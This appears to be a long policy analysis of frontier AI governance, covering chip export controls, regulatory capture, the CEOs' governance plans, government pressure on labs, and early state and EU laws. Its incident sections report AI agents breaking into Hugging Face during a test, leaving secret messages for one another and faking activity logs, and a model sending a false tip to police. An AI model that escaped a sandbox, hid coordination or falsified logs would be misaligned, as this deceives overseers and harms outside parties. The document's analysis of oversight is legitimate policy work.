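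By then China was less eager to buy. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese-made chips had meanwhile taken over the market. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but unreliable foreign supply gave its companies a much better reason to pay for one.

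In November 2026 the United States tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that could not buy a restricted chip had been able to rent one in a data centre abroad. The new rule, described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, treats remote access to powerful chips as an export and gives companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since, so Chinese developers had evidently come to rely on rented chips. SemiAnalysis also thinks these developers may now train more of their models at home, which would mean the rule had displaced some training to China.

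The effect on catastrophic risk is harder to judge than the effect on China. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*. If controls lengthen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Real governments do not follow this formula, but the direction of each effect is plausible. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the United States tightened the rules just as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping. The controls could have given him leverage or harmed the talks.

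A longer lead makes AI safer only if someone uses the time to be careful. American developers compete closely with one another, and a lead over China does not ease that pressure. Chips that China makes itself could also weaken a future agreement to limit AI, because the United States and its allies would find them harder to track than chips they had sold. The export controls have probably limited how much computing power China could use. It is unclear whether they have made a catastrophe less likely, and the case for them rests more on ordinary security than on safety.

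### Does talk of a race create one?

Research that calls AI a strategic prize may persuade governments to compete for it. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could encourage people to cut corners even if no race existed. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. Five months later a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. The essays made that recommendation easier to defend, though nobody has shown that they caused it.

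Mistaken beliefs about a rival have driven arms races before. In the late 1950s American experts and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Officials also have their own reasons to see AI as a contest, whatever American think tanks write. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

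Experiments show that wording alone can change whether people cooperate or compete. In 2004 Varda Liberman and colleagues had students play the same game under two names. About two thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", but only about a third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found that a similar effect disappeared when players moved one after the other, so that the second could see what the first had done. The name seems to have worked mainly by changing what players expected of each other. If governments behave similarly, talk of a race will do the most harm where they cannot check what their rivals are doing.

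## Do safety rules entrench the largest companies, or give governments too much power?

A rule can make AI safer and still give large companies or governments too much power. If only a few rich companies can afford to comply, they face less competition and gain more influence over the next rule. If officials decide which models reach the public, they can favour companies they like and punish those that criticise them.

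Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

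Small groups with a lot at stake tend to win contests over regulation. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to one company and costs 100 million people $2 each. The public loses twice as much as the company gains, but the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $2.

Supporters of a rule may still be sincere. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out that when American states banned Sunday alcohol sales, the bans benefited both Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who had the Sunday market to themselves. So we can't tell whether a safety rule is good or bad just from a company's profit or an advocate's good intentions.

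### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Regulation can favour large firms even if nobody lobbies for it, because many compliance costs do not grow with a company's size. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $5 million a year on testing, lawyers and reports:

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue with no exemption | Share if firms at or below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
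| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption, which resembles the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, cuts the heaviest burden from 10% to 1%. But it can discourage growth near the threshold. A company with a 10% profit margin needs $50 million of extra sales to cover $5 million in compliance costs, so one that grows from $490 million to $510 million ends up worse off. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties.

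The cost of paperwork alone is unlikely to keep anyone out of frontier AI, since a company that can raise $300 million to build a leading model can probably find another $5 million for compliance. Delay may matter more. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would spend that much during a 30-day review, while an established rival would keep earning money from its older models.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

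The best evidence on these effects comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. It covers firms of all sizes, with only narrow exceptions for small ones.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and an index of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of that rise came from vendors that handle personal data, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect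 lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and new releases fell by half in the following quarters. The apps that were never released may be the greater loss, since nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. The researchers estimated that users' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. The result relies heavily on when the changes occurred, because the regulation affected most of the store at once and left no good comparison group.

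These studies are a strong warning against an AI law that puts the same duties on every business that builds or uses a model, but weaker evidence about a law that covers a dozen frontier developers. Still, the websites' behaviour suggests an exemption may not fully protect small firms. A hospital or bank worried about its own liability might buy only from developers with an official certificate, even if the law doesn't require one.

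### When capture means having no rules

Stigler was mostly concerned with industries that wanted regulation, whereas AI companies have often wanted less of it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

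In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9. Officials' deference to prestigious companies and influence over the media each came up in 7. The interviews show what a small, mostly US-focused group believes, and they can't measure how much each channel affects policy.

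The public record supports their main worry. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

Campaign spending followed in August 2025, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on US elections. The network's organisers say they want a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Their first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave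 $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies are therefore funding both sides, but these early commitments against state rules were at least five times as large as Anthropic's donation.

A company's public position can also differ from its lobbying. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States should license the most capable models. A month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to make the EU's AI Act less burdensome for itself. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, and licensing future models is compatible with light rules for present ones. Still, legislators should ask what a company's lobbyists are requesting before they rely on its chief executive's statements.

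### Three plans from three chief executives

In June and July 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for governing frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found the plans remarkably similar. All three men want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, under US-led standards, and none wants a broad crackdown on AI. They differ most on how much power the state should have.

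| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | The Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency, among others |
| Who is in charge | The US government | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes, from the start | Only after the tests have proved reliable | Left open |
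| Main sanction | The government blocks or reverses a release | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Loss of access to frontier technology |

Amodei would let the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The law would also need safeguards against political favouritism. Government inspectors or government-licensed private evaluators could do the testing. Anthropic published a bill along these lines with the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

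In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers voluntarily submit models to a new body up to 30 days before release. The body would define frontier models by their benchmark scores and exempt models that score lower, including most work by start-ups and universities. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

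Altman's plan is the least specific about enforcement. He proposed a forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors would find it much harder to check a training run than an aircraft. OpenAI had given more detail on domestic policy a month earlier in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It wants a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian agency that tests models, and a federal framework that would build on recent state laws and displace state laws on the same risks. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* notes that the company left unclear what should happen if a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to release.

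### Are the plans self-serving?

Critics quickly suspected self-interest. In Kahn (2026), *A FINRA for AI?*, the technology analyst Carmi Levy calls Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Axios observes that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He was more positive about Hassabis's plan, which he preferred to direct government regulation.

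The exemption for less capable models addresses part of this criticism. The companies with the most to lose are those about to catch up with the leaders, especially those that publish their models' weights. Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models and expect developers to help fix critical flaws found after release. Developers cannot fix copies that other people have already downloaded. If the rule kept the best Chinese open-weight models out of the American market, the three companies would lose some of their strongest low-cost competition. But the difficulty of fixing published models is also a good safety reason to test them strictly. The rule would therefore appeal both to people concerned about safety and to companies that would gain from less competition, as in Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers.

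Amodei's proposal is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own products. The company could still benefit if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

The plans' institutional details give more cause for concern. Hassabis's body would get most of its money from industry and would at first consult the developers when designing its tests. FINRA's record shows why this matters. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

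But industry funding does not have to make a watchdog lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

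An AI standards body could copy this arrangement by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the evaluators itself. Amodei's plan for private evaluators would need a similar rule to stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making Hassabis's voluntary system compulsory. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the process. It is better to judge the plans by whether they include these safeguards than by the motives of the people who wrote them.

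### Who gets the full model?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks licensing would be dangerous even if the regulator were honest. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A government that insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the full model away from the public and allow access only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

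People inside the developer would still have the full model. They could modify it, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their advantage would grow. Anyone who wanted power would try to join the company, bribe its staff or steal the weights. The board that issued licences would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, so people would compete to control the board too. Howard thinks this gap in power could end in violence or domination.

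Howard argues that licensing would be unnecessary if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and most harmful if AI becomes extremely powerful, because it would then concentrate more power in the same few hands. He would instead regulate risky uses, hold people liable for what they do with a model, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and support open models so that many people could work on defences.

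The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides some support. According to a headline in Kahn's newsletter, the company said it had turned to a Chinese model to fight the attack because safeguards on American models got in the way.

But the break-in also exposes a weakness in Howard's argument. He wrote that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing. If testing counts as use, rules on use have to cover developers' internal work, which is much of what Howard wanted to avoid. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Progress since then has made this the weakest part of the essay.

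Howard is right about who would have the full model, but the cost of training had already limited the frontier to a few companies while the United States had no licensing law. A rule that let outsiders inspect internal models would reduce the advantage these companies would keep if left alone.

### What a government could do with a licence

A licence gives the government leverage over a company even if officials never refuse one. In a conversation taped at the White House in September 1972, President Nixon predicted "damnable, damnable problems" for the Washington Post, whose owner needed to renew its television licences. Challengers, some of them linked to Nixon, soon asked the Federal Communications Commission to take away the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company's share price fell sharply while the commission considered them.

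AI could make this kind of leverage much more dangerous. A ruler who wants to break the law has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to resist. If one government project built all the most capable AI, few domestic rivals could stop whoever controlled it.

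*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that merging competing teams would usually make an accident less likely. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought nevertheless concluded in 2024 that a single Western project would probably be a mistake. They were unsure whether it would slow the race with China or improve security, but thought it would clearly concentrate power. Someone who considers loss of control a greater danger than concentrated power could reasonably conclude the opposite.

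Public ownership would create a different conflict of interest. In June 2026 Altman was due to discuss Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the equity of the frontier developers for a national wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework*. The fund would give the public a share of the profits, but a government that blocked a dangerous model would reduce the value of its own investment.

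### How the US government used its leverage in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

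Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. The Pentagon had used two laws, and on 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one of them as unlawful retaliation. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

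Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon's refusal to use Claude would not be worrying by itself, because any customer may decline to buy a product with conditions it dislikes. The order to other companies turned a disagreement over a contract into a threat to Anthropic's whole business. Other developers that see this may decide that their own safety restrictions are too expensive to keep.

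The Commerce Department used another form of leverage in June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions later that month, after the company added cybersecurity safeguards.

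This order may have made the models safer, but outsiders could not judge whether it was fair. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The department often sends private letters restricting chip sales to particular foreign buyers, but had never used one this broadly. Anthropic said that the flaw behind the order was minor and that other developers' models had it too. Without a public explanation, nobody could rule out that officials had targeted the company because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.

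OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also came under pressure. At the end of June it could offer GPT-5.6 only to about 20 companies approved by the government (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). For nearly two weeks officials were in effect choosing which businesses could use the newest model, which is close to the division that Howard feared. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not specify them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had never needed permission, according to its *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions.

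These cases weaken the argument that a country can avoid political control of AI by not licensing it. Without a licensing law, officials who are worried about a model will use procurement rules, export controls or private requests, which have fewer safeguards than a well-written licensing law would. The cases also weaken the assumption that officials would use a licensing power only for safety.

### Ways to limit both kinds of power

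A narrow law is the simplest protection. It can exempt small firms, and a list of permitted reasons for blocking a model, like Amodei's four risks, gives a court something definite to check. Officials then could not block a model because of its political answers or because its developer had refused a military contract. They could still exaggerate a cyber risk, so the law would also need to require them to produce evidence.

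An independent regulator helps only if politicians can't easily replace its leaders. CAISI's record so far is not very reassuring. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would help, though American courts have become less willing to let Congress protect regulators this way. Higher pay and staff with technical skills would make the regulator less dependent on the companies for information.

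Dividing authority makes it harder for either a company or an official to control the outcome. One body could write the tests, another could run them, and a court could review a decision to block a model. But every extra step takes time. Judge Lin ruled more than five months after the designation, and the June export order ended before any court could have settled whether it was legal. To let officials act quickly in an emergency while making it harder for them to extend their powers indefinitely, a statute could allow them to block a release immediately for a short period, with the order lapsing unless a judge approved it.

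Governments can also publish what they decide and why. Just Security recommends that the Commerce Department explain the threat behind its order, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same restrictions. Some details would have to stay secret, since a full description of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. But even a short public summary would let rival companies and reporters see whether officials were treating similar models alike.

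Publishing the models is the most radical safeguard, because no company or ministry can then control who uses them. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, which already limits how much anyone can gain by controlling access. Open release protects better against cyberattacks than against an engineered virus, which an attacker could release long before anyone had a vaccine.

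## What have the first laws on frontier AI shown?

Opponents of early AI laws predicted that developers would leave, compliance would be expensive, poor definitions would become permanent, and a clumsy first law would provoke a backlash. Governments have now passed enough laws on frontier AI to check these predictions, but only roughly, because most of the laws are new. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until a year later.

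### From SB 1047 to Illinois

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The final text required only reasonable care, though Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the bill as imposing strict liability, which means liability without fault.

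Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 because its concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom warned in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations and applied its main duties only to companies with high revenue, so his objection applies to it too.

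| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, reasonable care, shutdown ability, yearly audit | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework, answer to a new state office | Publish a safety framework, yearly audit |
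| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Separate maximum for repeats |

The penalties shrank the most between SB 1047 and SB 53. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost $20 million for a model trained with $200 million of computing. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes.

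New York's bill also became milder. LawAI defended an earlier version, which it described as requiring "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The final law relies mostly on disclosure. Legislators also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

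Illinois then brought audits back with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as MeriTalk reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of the technology industry lobbied against it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, the check that Dean Ball had found missing. The audits do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

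So far, a weak first law has not prevented stronger ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three states coordinated their laws intentionally, with each new law adding to the previous one.

The definitions have been harder to improve. All three laws use the same $500 million revenue threshold, although the California Report warned against generic measures of company size. California and New York also share a compute threshold that may miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) orders the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The legislature would still have to adopt them, and other states that copied the old definitions would have to amend their own laws.

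### What Europe delayed

In Europe, the duties on frontier developers started on time, but the older rules on high-risk uses did not. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, due in May 2025, appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties it covers began. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

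That summer, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the duties for general-purpose models and the high-risk rules. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The final delay was 16 months for uses such as hiring and lending, and a year for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that standards bodies had not finished writing the European technical standards that companies usually follow to show that such systems comply. The Commission also wanted to make European rules cheaper to follow.

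This episode gives some support to people who worry about early rules. The part of the Act that needed more time was drafted in 2021, before anyone had written the standards it depended on. Negotiators added the frontier duties later, worded them broadly and left the details to a code that is easier to revise. But the frontier duties apply to far fewer companies, so they would probably have been easier to introduce anyway. The delay also showed that legislators can loosen a rule before it does much damage, although companies that had prepared for the original date wasted some money.

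The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. By December 2026, the Commission had held this power for only four months. Investigations of large companies usually take longer than that, so a lack of fines by then would not show that developers were complying or that the Commission was lenient.

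### Have developers left, and what has compliance cost?

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Nearly two years later, with SB 53 in force, KQED still described OpenAI as based in San Francisco. Moving would not have helped the company much, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, not by where its offices are.

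These laws did not cause the best-documented cases of withheld models in 2026. Anthropic shut off two models because of a federal export order, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards, according to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office. Meta withheld a multimodal model in Europe in 2024, a year before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

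This is some evidence against a mass departure, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect. If SB 53 gave each of ten developers an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, there would still be a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten stayed through the first year. Companies might also respond in ways that are hard to see, such as opening their next laboratory in another state.

The cost of compliance is harder to check, because SB 53 does not require companies to disclose it. The law probably adds little cost for the leading developers. The legislature noted in the statute that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a company can include the required report on a new model in the technical document it would have released anyway. But low costs under SB 53 would not show that SB 1047 would have been cheap to comply with. The Illinois audits should provide better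 evidence about costs, since California does not require audits.

SB 53 may also discourage companies from promising much, because it requires few specific promises but can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The developer can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July 2026, KQED reported a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition could explain this without the law, and Holden Karnofsky gave other reasons for Anthropic's change.

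Holding companies to rules they write themselves also gives them a reason to write vaguely, since they then have a good chance of winning disputes over what the rules require. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

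### What California's law made companies report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Any of these events counts:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
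- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". Most incidents on the list require that someone was hurt, and nobody was. According to KQED, the break-in did not qualify partly because the law excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

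The exclusion is narrower than that. It applies to a test designed to bring out deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The secret messages and faked logs look much like deception of the developer's monitoring. The state may still be right, because the deception must also show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, but the law gives no method for measuring that.

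The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face noticed it. The company announced on 16 July that an attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems, and OpenAI later traced them to its own test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

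The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July. SB 53's deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have started until about three months after the first break-in. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would therefore have made little difference, while a duty to monitor tests as they run might have made much more.

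Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He has a good argument, since the bill would have required a report if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. But officials could have disputed that increase as well. The bill's shutdown requirement would probably not have helped, because OpenAI could not have shut down a model to stop an attack it had not noticed.

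The missing audits may have mattered more. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine only 18 days in June and July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI would have found it harder to restrict an auditor with legal powers. But nobody can know whether a yearly audit would have led OpenAI to act on the warning in May. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

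Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported to California. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The emergency office must start producing anonymised summaries in January 2027. At the August hearing, Assembly committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

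A penalty would be easier to spot, because only the attorney general can seek one, and only in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation could still find violations other than a failure to report the break-in.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed a series of such events on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

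SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the tip. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and may well be below the law's compute threshold for frontier models, in which case the law only encourages a report. Even a frontier model's tip would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt, nobody stole any weights, and the model misled the police, not its developer. The law's list of crimes that can create a catastrophic risk includes murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not false reports. Anthropic still had to follow its safety framework and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither duty obviously covered one false tip.

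The other laws would not have helped either. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and their shorter deadlines apply only to serious incidents. The EU defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious damage to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, or certain violations of fundamental rights. A tip that went into a spam folder in Philadelphia is none of these. Pennsylvania's law on false reports targets people who knowingly give the police false information, and there is no sign that any employee meant to.

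Under SB 53, a developer would normally have reported a reportableincident confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Philadelphia police. The law requires a developer to notify the relevant local authority only when a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger.

A law on catastrophes can reasonably leave out a single false tip, since officials who received a report of every odd thing an AI agent did would soon stop reading them. But aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a similar event may kill people next time, and an agent that can file a false report can also interfere with something more important than a tip line. SB 53 gives California no systematic way to notice a rise in small incidents, so the state could mistake an absence of reports for a sign of safety.

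### Backlash or bargaining?

The push to override state AI laws began before any state had a law on frontier models, so it was not a backlash against trouble caused by premature laws of that kind. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. SB 1047 had alarmed many technology companies by then, and that alarm may have helped opponents of state laws organise. But the bill had been vetoed, so no company had ever had to pay to comply with it.

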